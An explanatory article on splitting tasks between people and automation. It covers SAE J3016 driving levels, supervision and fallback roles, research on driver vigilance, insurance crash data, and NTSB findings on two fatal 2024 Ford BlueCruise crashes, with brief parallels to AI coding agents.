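# Automating some subfunctions of a task while humans keep the rest

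## What does it mean to automate part of a task?

Automation means that a machine carries out a function that a person used to perform. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, take this definition from earlier work in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together. The definition covers a single function, but most tasks consist of several. Driving, for example, includes steering, braking, watching other road users and signalling to them. A machine can take over some of these subfunctions while people keep the rest.

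Engineers call deciding which parts of a task go to people and which to machines function allocation, and they have long argued about how to do it. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reprints a list that Fitts edited in 1951. According to the list, people were better at improvising and exercising judgment, while machines were better at responding quickly, repeating routine work and doing many things at once. A designer can use it to assign each part of a task to the better performer. But the list omits watching the other party, stepping in when it fails, and answering for the result, which is where much of the trouble with divided tasks starts.

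### A car on a motorway and a change to an online shop

A driver joins a motorway and switches on two features. Lane centring detects the lane markings and steers the car between them. Adaptive cruise control holds a chosen speed and slows the car when the vehicle ahead is slower. The driver no longer steers or works the pedals, but still watches for debris and merging lorries, and monitors both features. This arrangement is Level 2 in J3016, the engineering association SAE International's standard for classifying driving automation.

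The second example comes from software. An online shop wants its discount codes to expire at midnight in the customer's time zone instead of the server's. Someone specifies the change, which includes deciding what happens when a customer is travelling. A developer writes the code and tests it on cases with known answers. The developer then opens a pull request, a proposal to change the code the whole team shares, and a colleague reviews it. The team merges the pull request, which means accepting it into the main version, and deploys that version to the servers customers use. The team then monitors it for errors and complaints, and rolls back to the previous version if orders start to fail.

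The software task has eight steps: specifying, writing, testing, reviewing, merging, deploying, monitoring and rolling back. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a code editor or a terminal. It can write the code, run the tests and open the pull request. People may keep some or all of the other steps.

The two examples differ in timing. In the car, steering, speed control and watching the road all happen at once, and a mistake can cause harm within a second or two. The software steps mostly happen one after another, hours or days apart, and the team can restore the old code, though it can't undo orders already filled at the wrong price.

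### Performing, supervising, fallback and answerability

Someone who says "the machine does it" about the motorway car probably means that the feature performs the steering continuously. That leaves open who supervises the steering, who takes over when it fails, and who is answerable for the result. Different parties can hold each of these roles.

An automated system changes a person's job only if it keeps performing part of the task. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) excludes automatic emergency braking from driving automation because it acts only for a moment and does not change the driver's role. Lane centring counts because it steers continuously, whether or not anything unusual happens.

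SAE International defines supervision as monitoring the driving automation feature, responding when it does something inappropriate, and completing whatever else the driving requires. A driver supervises adaptive cruise control when she notices the gap to the car ahead shrinking in a curve and brakes. Waiting for a warning tone would not be enough. The standard compares this to a fire alarm, which a person can hear without having monitored it.

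One of the standard's parking examples physically separates performing a task from supervising it. The driver gets out and holds down a button on the key fob while the car parks itself. If a dog runs into the car's path, the driver lets go and the car stops. The car does all the steering and braking, but the manoeuvre is safe only if the driver is watching.

Fallback is the response when a system fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for. SAE International treats fallback as a function separate from driving, and notes that a system may be capable of one without the other. For example, a feature can do all the driving in motorway traffic jams, with no need for anyone in the car to supervise it, and still rely on a person for fallback. If it reaches a crash scene that it cannot get around, it alerts the person in the driver's seat, who takes over and drives around the wreck.

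None of this determines who is responsible for the result. SAE International does not assign responsibility, and it cautions that words such as "driver" and "operator" may have legal meanings that differ from its own. Lawmakers can assign responsibility as they choose. According to *Érdekes döntést hozott az ENSZ, a magyar autósokat is érintheti* (2026), a report on the Hungarian motoring site Vezess, new United Nations rules let Level 2 systems begin some manoeuvres, such as changing lanes or overtaking, without the driver's separate approval. If the manoeuvre causes an accident or breaks a traffic rule, the driver is responsible, even if the system both decided on the manoeuvre and carried it out.

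A crash in China's Jiangxi Province in October 2025 shows how the four can be divided between a system and a driver. A car was travelling on an expressway with its driving assistance engaged, and the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. The car failed to detect a broken-down semi-trailer in its lane and ran into it, killing a family of three. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports the official finding that the primary causes were the driver's over-reliance on the system and distraction. The system was performing the driving task, while supervision and fallback were left to the driver, who, according to the investigators, was attending to neither. The finding was not a verdict on liability, but it attributed the crash mainly to the driver's conduct, even though the car had also missed the trailer.

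City News Service adds that carmakers had often escaped blame after such accidents by arguing that the feature only assisted the driver, who had not paid attention. Under China's new mandatory standards, carmakers will bear some legal responsibility for systems that do all the driving under set conditions, including those that still need a person as fallback. Such a rule shifts some responsibility to the carmaker, though the person in the seat may have the same duty to take over as before.

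The same separation applies to the discount codes. Suppose an agent writes the change. To supervise the agent, a developer has to follow its work and stop it when it goes wrong, not just receive the finished code. The fallback is whoever is on call when orders start failing, quite possibly an engineer who has never seen the pull request. Customers will hold the shop responsible, and the shop may hold the colleague who approved the merge responsible. If that colleague had four minutes for the review and no way of knowing how the agent had interpreted the specification, there is a responsibility gap. A responsibility gap is a part of a task that no party performs, or that the party held responsible lacked the knowledge, time or authority to perform.

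### Dividing by subfunction and dividing by case

People and a machine can divide a task in two basic ways. In a split by subfunction, the machine does certain activities in every case and people do the others. In the motorway car, for example, the features steer and control speed wherever they are engaged, and the driver does the rest of the driving on those same stretches. In a split by case, the machine does the whole task in routine cases and people do the whole task in exceptional ones. The online shop would have this kind of split if an agent took every routine update of a third-party code library through all eight steps and engineers did the same for anything unusual.

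Older human factors terms come close to this distinction but don't quite match it. Sheridan and Verplank, quoted by de Winter and colleagues, wrote in 1978 that human and computer *share* control when they work on the same task at the same time, and *trade* control when they work on it at different times. Inagaki divides sharing into three kinds. In the first, the machine extends the person's own strength, as power steering does. In the second, it relieves the person of some effort, as a lane-keeping system does by adding a little torque. In both, person and machine act on the same function together, so neither splits the task. Only the third kind, partitioning, splits the task by subfunction, as when the driver steers and the computer controls the speed. A split by case is a form of trading in which the kind of case determines who has the task. Control can also change hands for other reasons,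 for example because the operator is tired.

Whether a task is shared or traded depends on what counts as the task. Inagaki classifies it as sharing when a driver steers while a computer controls the speed. De Winter and colleagues say that speed control is traded when a driver uses adaptive cruise control. These descriptions are compatible because the person and the machine both work on the task of driving, while the machine alone handles the narrower task of keeping a distance to the vehicle ahead until the driver takes over. Anyone who claims that a person and a machine share a task therefore needs to say where the task begins and ends.

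Most real arrangements split a task both by subfunction and by the conditions in which the system operates. SAE International describes the system's role and its operating conditions as independent, and merges them into one set of levels only for simplicity. A cruise control feature built for motorways in fair weather controls the speed on a dry motorway while the driver does the rest, but on a country road in the rain the driver does everything.

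Aircraft show why a fixed division of functions is often impractical. Inagaki uses the example of lateral navigation (where the aircraft heads) and vertical navigation (how it climbs and descends). Pilots usually handle both at takeoff. During the climb they may keep lateral navigation and automate vertical navigation. In cruise they often automate both, and in the descent they may take one back. A fixed division would have to automate only lateral navigation, only vertical navigation, both, or neither at all times. Inagaki considers all four options impractical and concludes that designers have to decide "who does what and when". If the division changes over time, somebody has to manage the changeovers.

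### The work that a division creates

Managing changeovers is work that did not exist when one person did everything. *Requirements for effective function allocation*, a critical review of research on teams of people and automated agents, generalizes this point. It calls the functions needed to reach the goal taskwork. Dividing taskwork among different agents creates a need for teamwork, which is the further functions that coordinate them. Each agent must be capable of each function it receives and of the whole set at once, including teamwork. For example, a driver who can steer and monitor well may still be unable to monitor for an hour and then steer well at a second's notice.

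Handing over control is the most visible of the new jobs. Inagaki points out that someone has to decide when control should pass and to whom, and that it matters who decides. He describes pilots who have finished programming an automatic landing when the air traffic controller sends them to the opposite end of the runway because of strong winds. That approach lies over mountains and has no equipment for automatic landing. The pilots have to disengage the autopilot and fly this harder approach by hand, under time pressure and without having planned to.

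The second new job is monitoring the automation. A driver using lane centring has to check that the system is steering properly, which she does not have to do when she steers by hand. Carmakers may also add a system that checks whether she is paying attention. SAE International lists this kind of user monitoring mainly as a countermeasure to misuse, including over-reliance.

The job of combining the parts is easier to overlook. A driver who controls both steering and speed slows before a bend without treating them as separate tasks. Once a machine controls the speed, somebody has to make sure that the speed suits the steering. Inagaki describes a deadly mismatch of this kind in the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. When an automatic warning alerted the pilots to terrain ahead, they immediately began to climb, but they did not retract the speed brake they had extended earlier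 to descend. Nothing checked that the aircraft's settings fitted together, so it climbed at maximum thrust with the speed brake still out. Inagaki believes that a mechanism to retract the brake automatically could have prevented the crash.

Splitting a task between a writer and a reviewer created extra work for software teams before they had agents. A developer who writes, reviews and deploys a change alone doesn't need to explain it to anyone. When someone else reviews the change, the developer describes it in the pull request because the reviewer has to reconstruct what the developer already knew. When an agent writes the change, the reviewer still has to do this, and may have no colleague to ask.

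In driverless vehicles, the new work created by automation has become an occupation. SAE International describes a vehicle that stops because an object in its lane appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the vehicle to go on. A human driver could have made that judgement alone. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, or AVSC (2026), an industry programme, has published guidance on how to train, qualify and periodically retrain these assistants, with advice on their screen design and well-being. The new work may well be lighter than the work it replaces, since one vehicle will not need help all day, but it still has to be counted, and a comparison of only the old driver and the new software leaves it out.

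### When the parts add up

SAE International defines completing the driving task as performing all of its subtasks fully, whether the driver, the system or both together do so. The motorway car can hardly fall short of this, because whatever its features do not do belongs to the driver by definition. The standard assigns roles according to the design of the system, not what anyone actually does. The 2026 edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions* keeps the rule that a driver who fails to monitor the road with adaptive cruise control engaged still has the role of driver. This is sensible for a classification, because otherwise a feature would change its level every time the driver glanced at a phone. It also means that every subtask is assigned on paper even when, as in Jiangxi, nobody is performing one of them.

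A software team that has an agent write its code must decide for itself who is responsible for the remaining steps, and it may never do so explicitly. Inagaki warns of this problem where designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people, and he imagines the operator asking, "Am I supposed to be responsible for this function, or is the automation?" A division can fail because nobody noticed that a part existed, because the person formally assigned to it cannot do it in the time available, or because that person could do it but does not. These failures call for different remedies, but they can look much the same after an accident. Driving, aviation and software all raise the question of when a task divided among different parties still gets done in full.

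## How does SAE J3016 divide driving at Levels 1 and 2?

For cars, SAE International starts from a list of what driving consists of. It calls the whole the dynamic driving task, or DDT, and names six subtasks:

1. steering, or lateral vehicle motion control
2. speeding up and slowing down, or longitudinal vehicle motion control
3. monitoring the road, which means detecting, recognizing and classifying objects and events and preparing a response
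4. carrying out the response
5. planning manoeuvres
6. making the vehicle noticeable to others with lights, horn, signals or gestures

Monitoring the road and responding to it together make up object and event detection and response, or OEDR.

All six subtasks happen in real time. Deciding whether, when and where to travel is strategic, and stays outside the DDT. SAE International takes this idea from a scheme J. A. Michon published in 1985, which also separates tactical decisions, such as when to overtake or what speed is appropriate, from operational ones, such as the small corrections that keep a car in its lane. Managing speed can feel like one activity to a driver, but holding 110 kilometres an hour is operational and deciding that 110 is too fast for the rain is tactical. Adaptive cruise control holds the speed, but the driver still has to decide whether it is appropriate.

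SAE International's page for J3016 lists 30 April 2021 as the latest revision, so the rule that a neglectful driver is still the driver comes from the 2021 text. In August 2021, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and SAE International published a technically equivalent text as the publicly available specification PAS 22736, which ISO's catalogue still lists as published. A project to revise it began on 8 August 2023. ISO and SAE International plan to publish the successor as a technical specification, and the project's number indicates that it is a committee draft.

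### One control or both

At Level 1 the system either steers or controls the speed, and at Level 2 it does both at once. The table compares the roles SAE International gives the system and the person, up to Level 3.

| Level | What the system does while it is running | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained part of the driving, though it may warn or intervene for a moment | Does all the driving |
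| 1 | Steers or controls the speed; switches off at once when the driver asks | Does the rest of the driving; supervises the system and intervenes as necessary; decides when to use it; takes over all the driving at once when the situation requires it or the driver wants to |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed; switches off at once when the driver asks | Has the same four duties as at Level 1 |
| 3 | Does all the driving within its operating conditions; alerts the person in good time when it cannot continue | Need not supervise; takes over, or brings the car to a safe stop, after an alert or an evident failure |

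The level describes whichever features are running, so it can change during a trip. SAE International's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), a one-page chart for the public, gives either lane centring or adaptive cruise control as the example for Level 1, and both running together for Level 2. A motorway driver who starts with adaptive cruise control and then switches on lane centring has moved from Level 1 to Level 2.

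In SAE International's example of Level 1, the car steers itself into a parallel parking space while the driver works the pedals and supervises the steering. In the Level 2 version, the car also works the pedals, and the driver supervises. If a pedestrian steps off the kerb behind the car, the driver must notice and stop in both versions. At Level 1 she does this by changing the speed she is already controlling, while at Level 2 she has to interrupt a manoeuvre that the car is performing.

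### Why the driver still has to watch everything

A machine has to detect the lane to keep a car in it, and SAE International counts this detection as part of lateral control. Adaptive cruise control likewise has to detect the vehicle ahead to keep its distance. Features at Levels 1 and 2 therefore do some object and event detection and response (OEDR), but only what they need for the steering or speed control they perform. SAE International calls this limited OEDR, meaning that the feature cannot recognize or respond to some events. The driver has to complete the detection and response.

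SAE International puts ordinary cruise control at Level 0 because it holds a set speed without responding to external events, such as changes in the traffic ahead. A feature therefore needs some detection to count as Level 1, and it stays at Level 1 or 2 as long as the driver has to complete the detection. One Level 2 feature might respond only to lane markings and the vehicle ahead, while another might also respond to traffic lights and pedestrians. With either feature, the driver must catch whatever it misses.

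To watch only for the events that a Level 1 or 2 feature will miss, the driver would have to know in advance what they are. J3016 does not list them, and they differ from one feature to the next. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for J3016, described the driver's task more broadly in a 2021 interview with SAE International. She said the driver must keep monitoring the road and be prepared to take over at any time, with or without notice, for example when something falls off the truck ahead. Steering can pass between the driver and the feature, but in effect the driver must always watch for everything, including the events that the feature also detects.

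The definition of a system failure reflects this. If the camera behind a Level 1 steering feature breaks and the feature can no longer detect lane markings reliably, SAE International counts that as a failure. It does not count a brief lapse caused by the feature's inherent design limits, provided the feature can otherwise keep doing its part. A feature that was not designed to recognize a mattress in the lane is working as intended when it does not respond to one. The car may hit the mattress if the driver does nothing, and the driver may get no warning.

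SAE International's summary table of the levels divides the DDT into only two columns, motion control and OEDR, so planning manoeuvres and signalling have no column of their own. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver plans and signals because the driver does whatever the system does not. United Nations rules now let some Level 2 systems start a lane change without the driver's separate approval, which means that the system does part of the manoeuvre planning. Such a system can still be Level 2 because the levels state minimum capabilities, and it differs from a Level 3 system if the driver still has to complete the OEDR. Two Level 2 features can therefore leave the driver with noticeably different work.

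### Four duties that stay the same

The driver's four duties at Level 2 repeat those at Level 1 almost word for word. The only difference, which seems not to matter, is that SAE International has the driver determine when "engagement or disengagement" is appropriate at Level 1 and when "engagement and disengagement" is at Level 2.

At both levels the driver performs the remainder of the DDT, but what remains depends on which subtasks are automated. With adaptive cruise control alone, the remainder includes steering, which occupies the driver's hands and eyes continuously. With lane centring alone, it includes working the pedals. At Level 2 the system does both, and for long stretches of motorway the remainder may consist almost entirely of watching. On its public chart, SAE International tells people using Level 2 features that they are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you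 are not steering". This is correct under J3016's definitions, but far from what most people mean by driving.

A driver who must take over immediately has no time to prepare. In the example of the broken camera, the feature displays a malfunction message in the centre console and switches off at the same moment, so the driver has to resume steering at once. At Level 1 she was already controlling the speed, but at Level 2 she may have been controlling neither the speed nor the steering.

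To decide when to use a feature, the driver also needs to know what conditions it is designed for. SAE International requires every Level 3 feature to monitor its own operating conditions and to prevent its use outside them, but has no such requirement for Levels 1 and 2. A lane-centring feature meant for motorways may therefore let the driver switch it on along a winding country road.

The change from Level 2 to Level 3 is much larger than the change from Level 1 to Level 2, which gives the system only one more axis of control. At Level 3, the system also takes over the rest of the OEDR, the manoeuvre planning and the signalling, and the person no longer has to supervise. SAE International calls this person a "fallback-ready user" instead of a driver. She must be receptive, meaning that she can turn her attention to an alert or an obvious failure. She is expected to notice and take over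 if a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, but she isn't expected to notice if the glass falls out of a wing mirror.

A Level 3 system also has to give the person in the driver's seat time to take over. When a radar sensor fails, the system alerts that person, slows the vehicle and keeps driving for several seconds while they prepare. Wendling told SAE International that it makes no sense to hand over the driving in a situation that is critical for both safety and time, so a Level 3 vehicle has to manage all such situations itself. She said the committee had tried to draw a "very bright line" between Levels 0 to 2, where the person in the driver's seat is driving, and Levels 3 to 5, where that person is free to do something else.

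### What a level number means

J3016 comes with three rules for reading the levels, and each departs from how people tend to use the numbers.

As the case of the neglectful driver shows, a user's role is the one they are expected to perform, even if they don't perform it. SAE International derives roles from the system's design and the instructions to the user. This rule has a stranger result at Level 3, where a user who falls asleep is still classed as the fallback-ready user. By definition, a fallback-ready user is receptive to alerts, and a sleeping person may well not be. The classification fits the definition only if "fallback-ready user" refers to a role that someone is expected to perform.

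Levels also reflect what the manufacturer intended. According to SAE International, no complete set of tests could conclusively establish the level of an automated driving feature. A test can show what a car did on the roads where it was tried, but not whether the design relies on a person to deal with everything else. A car that drives for an hour without help might therefore be Level 2, Level 3 or Level 4. A prototype designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 while a test driver supervises it from behind the wheel, and a Level 5 feature remains Level 5 even if it meets one road it can't handle.

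This gives the manufacturer considerable control over what the driver has to do. Wendling thought that outside pressure would keep manufacturers from misstating the level. A company that advertised Level 3, but whose feature alerted drivers whenever they looked away for more than two seconds, would face serious liability, and its competitors would probably expose it. Such pressure is a reasonable check on claiming too high a level, but a weaker one on claiming too low a level. A manufacturer may still designate a feature Level 2 when it can handle nearly every situation on a motorway, and the driver then has to supervise all of it. Level 2 is the correct designation if the driver sometimes has to intervene without warning, but it may also be the level at which drivers find it hardest to believe that they are needed.

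The last rule is that levels are nominal, meaning that they name kinds of arrangement. SAE International says that they imply no ranking by merit, sophistication or order of deployment. There are also no fractional levels, such as Level 2.5. A Level 3 feature that can bring the car to a safe stop in most circumstances is still Level 3, because a person has to be ready for the other circumstances. The industry has often ignored this rule. Some suppliers have advertised "Level 2-Plus", to which Wendling responded that there are no in-betweens. City News Service reports that "L2.9 smart driving" was a marketing slogan in China.

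The case against fractional levels is good. The OEDR is either completed or it isn't, and a driver at "Level 2.9" would not know whether she could stop watching. Wendling's example of a driverless vehicle stuck behind a double-parked car shows how sharply the levels can separate similar arrangements. To get past, the vehicle has to cross a double yellow line into the oncoming lane. It is Level 3 if a person in a control room steers it round with a joystick, but Level 4 if that person sends instructions and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself.

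The idea that the levels imply no order is harder to accept, because SAE International numbers them from 0 to 5, refers to Levels 1 and 2 as "the lower two levels", and describes them as a step-wise progression. The numbering can lead readers to conclude wrongly that Level 2 is a more advanced version of Level 1 and so needs less of the driver.

### Whether a person can fill the role

J3016 defines the driver's role by what the driver is expected to do. At Level 2, the driver must keep watching the system, notice anything it misses, and take over immediately, even after it has steered correctly for an hour. A feature is Level 2 whether or not people can do this reliably.

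SAE International replies that J3016 is a descriptive taxonomy that imposes no requirements and implies no judgement about how well a system performs. A feature described as Level 4 that sometimes relies on a remote person for fallback is really Level 3, but this does not imply that it is unsafe. Wendling similarly called J3016 "a convention" that could have been different, and defended it as comprehensive and internally coherent. She said other SAE committees were working on driver monitoring and on how drivers and automation interact.

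This seems right as a defence of the definitions. A hospital rota that assigns forty patients to one nurse can be accurate, but it isn't evidence that all forty are receiving care. Fixed roles also make it possible to say what an inattentive driver has failed to do.

The reply is less convincing as a defence of how people use the levels. SAE International's stated purposes for J3016 include clarifying the driver's role and answering questions of scope for laws and regulations. Chinese regulators have since issued one mandatory standard for Level 2 systems and another for Levels 3 and 4. Once a regulator sorts vehicles by level, it has to determine whether drivers can do what Level 2 expects of them, using evidence that the taxonomy does not contain.

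The four duties are practically identical at Levels 1 and 2, but J3016 gives a reason to doubt that they are equally easy to perform at both. It notes that monitoring the user is useful mainly at Levels 2 and 3, because evidence from the field had not shown significant misuse or abuse of Level 1 features. A plausible explanation is that drivers can stop paying attention more easily when they neither steer nor work the pedals than when they still have to do one of these. J3016's note does not offer this explanation, and testing it requires evidence about how drivers behave.

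Wendling said in 2021 that every Level 2 system on the road had some form of driver monitoring. General Motors' Super Cruise, for example, uses a camera that faces the driver and switches itself off if the driver is not paying enough attention. J3016 does not require driver monitoring, so a feature that steered and controlled the speed without it would still be Level 2.

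## What do drivers do when the car steers and controls its speed?

People are bad at watching a Level 2 system. When people watch for a rare signal, they tend to miss it more often as time passes, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two fatal crashes in 2024 involving Ford cars that were steering and controlling their own speed. Its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), cites decades of research from several industries to conclude that people are poorly suited to monitoring automation.

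### Why watching is harder than driving

A driver who is steering has to look at the road. If she looks away for three seconds in a bend, the car starts to leave its lane, and she notices at once that she looked away for too long. With lane centring on, she can look away for just as long and the car will stay in its lane. Some drivers then stop paying attention, and the NTSB distinguishes those who drift off without meaning to, typically because too little is happening to hold their attention, from those who deliberately do something else, such as texting or watching a video.

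Overreliance means using automation without monitoring it properly, or using it in conditions it was not designed for. It often develops because the system has worked well so far. Suppose a car encounters a situation it cannot handle once every 20,000 miles. A driver who covers 12,000 miles a year may go well over a year without seeing it fail, and each uneventful trip makes monitoring seem unnecessary. She has very few chances to learn the system's limits, and the first failure may be fatal. Reading the owner's manual helps only at the start, because drivers keep revising their idea of what the system can do as they use it.

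People are also more likely to miss hazards that are rare, even when they are looking at the road. Wolfe and colleagues (2019), whose experiment NTSB cites, showed people short clips of road scenes, half of which contained a hazard. Younger viewers could spot 80% of the hazards in clips lasting about a quarter of a second, and older viewers could do so in just under half a second. When Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) put hazards in only 1% of scenes, viewers missed sudden, obvious ones in 57% of trials. This problem is not limited to Level 2, since drivers who steer for themselves also rarely meet a stationary car on a motorway, but they usually have more than a brief glance in which to notice it.

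### What drivers do in everyday use

According to the NTSB, several studies that recorded people on ordinary trips found that drivers handle phones and built-in screens more, and look away from the road for longer, when a Level 2 system is on than when they drive manually. Owners of cars from three manufacturers told Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) that they were more likely to do other things while using the system, and that they believed this was safer than doing them while driving manually.

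Many Level 2 systems check for attention by sensing whether the driver's hands are turning the wheel slightly. Mueller and colleagues (2025) found that drivers using such a system got a first warning for having their hands off the wheel every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph. Some of these drivers may have forgotten, while others may have learned to wait for the warning and then touch the wheel. The average doesn't show how many did each, but neither group was following the manual. Before a fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds.

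The NTSB cites interviews by Lin, Ma and Zhang (2018) on how Tesla drivers adapt as evidence that people may disengage when they judge the risk to be low. This is sensible up to a point. Checking messages on an empty straight is less risky than doing so among merging lorries, but an empty straight is also where a driver is least likely to expect a stopped car.

J3016's remark about the lack of evidence for misuse at Level 1 suggests that adding steering to speed control changes behaviour more than speed control alone does. NTSB cites two findings consistent with this. In a four-week field trial, Reagan and colleagues (2025) found that drivers engaged in considerably more unrelated activities with a carmaker's later system, which could steer for longer without interruption, than with its earlier one. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) found that drivers stay more engaged when they can steer along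 with the system and it holds the lane less precisely. They can feel the car wander a little, which discourages them from relying on the system. Driving may therefore be safer overall when the system does its own part slightly worse.

Neither result is conclusive, because the later system may have differed from the earlier one in other ways, and neither result compares Level 2 with speed control alone. A better test would record where the same drivers looked during some weeks with only adaptive cruise control and others with automated steering as well.

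### What crash and insurance records show

If drivers pay less attention at Level 2, crash rates should rise, unless the automatic steering prevents about as many crashes as the inattention causes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), have looked for a benefit from Level 2 systems. IIHS (2024) reports their results for Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and for BMW and Mini cars from 2013 to 2017.

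HLDI used claims from insurers that cover 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States. Claims for damage to other people's vehicles were 8% lower for Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Adding adaptive cruise control brought no further benefit, and neither did ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system. For the BMW and Mini cars, warning and emergency braking came with a 13% reduction in these claims, and adding adaptive cruise control came with a 25% reduction. BMW's Level 2 system brought no further statistically significant reduction. Adaptive cruise control may have helped in the BMW and Mini cars, but adding automated steering did not measurably help in either group.

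Claims do not show what kind of road a crash happened on or whether the system was switched on. Most drivers use Level 2 only occasionally and mainly on fast roads, so car-park bumps could hide a real benefit. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore examined police-reported crashes of the same models in 17 states from 2013 to 2022. She counted only the types of crash that Level 2 might prevent, and analysed motorways and other roads separately. For the Rogue, the rates at which cars ran into the vehicle ahead looked promising:

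| Features on the Rogue | Front-to-rear crash rate, compared with cars without crash avoidance features |
|---|---|
| Forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking | 49% lower |
| The same, plus adaptive cruise control | 54% lower |
| ProPILOT Assist | 62% lower |

Crashes in which the car left its lane were also 44% less frequent for Rogues that had both ProPILOT Assist and lane departure prevention.

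However, the apparent benefit from ProPILOT Assist was the same on slow roads as on fast ones. Drivers have little reason to switch on lane centring in town, and below 37 mph ProPILOT Assist centres the car only when there is another vehicle to follow. If the system were preventing crashes, its benefit should have been larger on the roads where people use it. The equal benefit suggests that the cars or their drivers differed in some other way.

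Cicchino identified headlights as a likely explanation for the differences in crash rates among Nissan Rogues. Rogues of that period had poorly rated headlights unless the buyer chose a premium package, and those with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better ones. The differences in crash rates were greatest in the dark. For the BMWs, she could study only lane departure crashes, because the cars with Level 2 automation also had a more advanced system for preventing front-to-rear crashes. She found no significant effect on lane departure crashes.

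David Harkey, the president of IIHS, concluded that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". The evidence supports him on the lack of a proven safety benefit, but unlike those features, partial automation can tempt drivers to stop watching the road. The evidence also does not show that Level 2 makes driving more dangerous. Cicchino could not tell whether the system was on in any given crash, so her rates include much driving without it, which would make any harm or benefit look smaller. The cars were also between five and eleven years old by 2024, and newer systems may do better. In favour of these systems, IIHS notes that drivers using adaptive cruise control follow at longer distances and change lanes less often.

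Carmakers are better placed to know when a system is on, but their safety figures can make it look safer than it is. Drivers use Level 2 mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads, so comparing those miles with all driving favours the system. The figures also include only the crashes that the carmaker finds out about. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within the 30 seconds before the crash. Ford filed 35 reports up to December 2025, and 16 of them were based on information from the driver or the driver's representative. Ford learned of one of the two crashes described below from a post on an owners' forum two weeks later, and of the other when NTSB contacted it a month later.

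### San Antonio, February 2024

Both crashes involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, which lets the driver take both hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph on certain mapped motorways. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head, and the system alerts the driver after five continuous seconds of looking away from the road. If the driver keeps looking away, the alerts escalate and the car eventually slows down.

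At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a Mach-E on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, at 74.7 mph (120 km/h), just above the 70 mph limit. A Honda CR-V was stopped in his lane. The NTSB could not establish why, though its driver had about four times the blood alcohol level at which Texas presumes a driver to be drunk. The Mach-E hit the Honda without braking or swerving and killed the Honda's driver.

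The road was straight and lit, and an attentive driver would have had the Honda in view for about 12 seconds. The driver ahead saw it and changed lanes. The man in the Mach-E showed no signs of intoxication, and he had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. He was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. BlueCruise alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds before the crash and again at 8 seconds.

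The car recorded that, in the last five seconds, the driver looked at the screen for a total of 4.0 seconds and at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The monitoring system classified him as attentive throughout, because a 0.2-second glance at the road was enough to reset its five-second timer. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. He later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road".

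Each of the San Antonio driver's glances at the screen was shorter than the two seconds that NHTSA recommends as a maximum in its guidelines for in-car devices. The danger came from how little he looked at the road between them, always for less than half a second at a time. In a simulator experiment with manual driving, Horrey and Wickens (2007) introduced a hazard about 2.5 seconds from collision just after drivers looked back at the road. Drivers who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took two seconds on average to respond.

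### Philadelphia, March 2024

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman was driving through roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The limit was 45 mph, and her Mach-E was travelling at 72.4 mph (117 km/h). A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E struck the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of the two stopped cars died. One was standing on the road, and the other was apparently getting out of his car.

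The NTSB estimates that the Mach-E driver's blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, against a legal limit of 0.08. She had also used cannabis, though the tests could not show how recently. The monitoring system recorded her as looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before impact. But the one picture it saved, from two seconds before impact, shows her holding a dark rectangular object that looked like a phone at the top of the steering wheel.

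Investigators put another person in the same position in another Mach-E and asked him to look at a phone held there. The system recorded him as looking through the windscreen whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The camera sits below the top of the wheel and faces the driver, so it cannot see what is between the driver's eyes and the road.

The Elantra would have been visible for about five seconds at her speed and nearly eight at the speed limit. She may have had less time, because another car swerved around the Elantra shortly before the crash and could have blocked her view. The NTSB could not determine when that car changed lanes.

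### Why neither car braked

Three features might have reacted to the stationary vehicles. The first was adaptive cruise control, but Ford had designed it not to slow down for them at these speeds. Above 65 mph, it ignores any vehicle its sensors have never detected moving. Ford told NTSB that signs, bridges and overpasses can look like stationary vehicles at long range, and that braking for these objects would endanger the traffic behind.

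Automatic emergency braking has no such speed cut-off, but it brakes only when the camera and radar together give the highest level of confidence that there is a hazard. In Philadelphia, they registered the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, with the lowest level of confidence. Forward collision warning, which needs less certainty, requested an alert in the last 0.2 seconds. The equivalent records from San Antonio are missing because a module failed to store them. Ford said it would not expect current systems of this type to brake for a stationary vehicle at night and at motorway speed.

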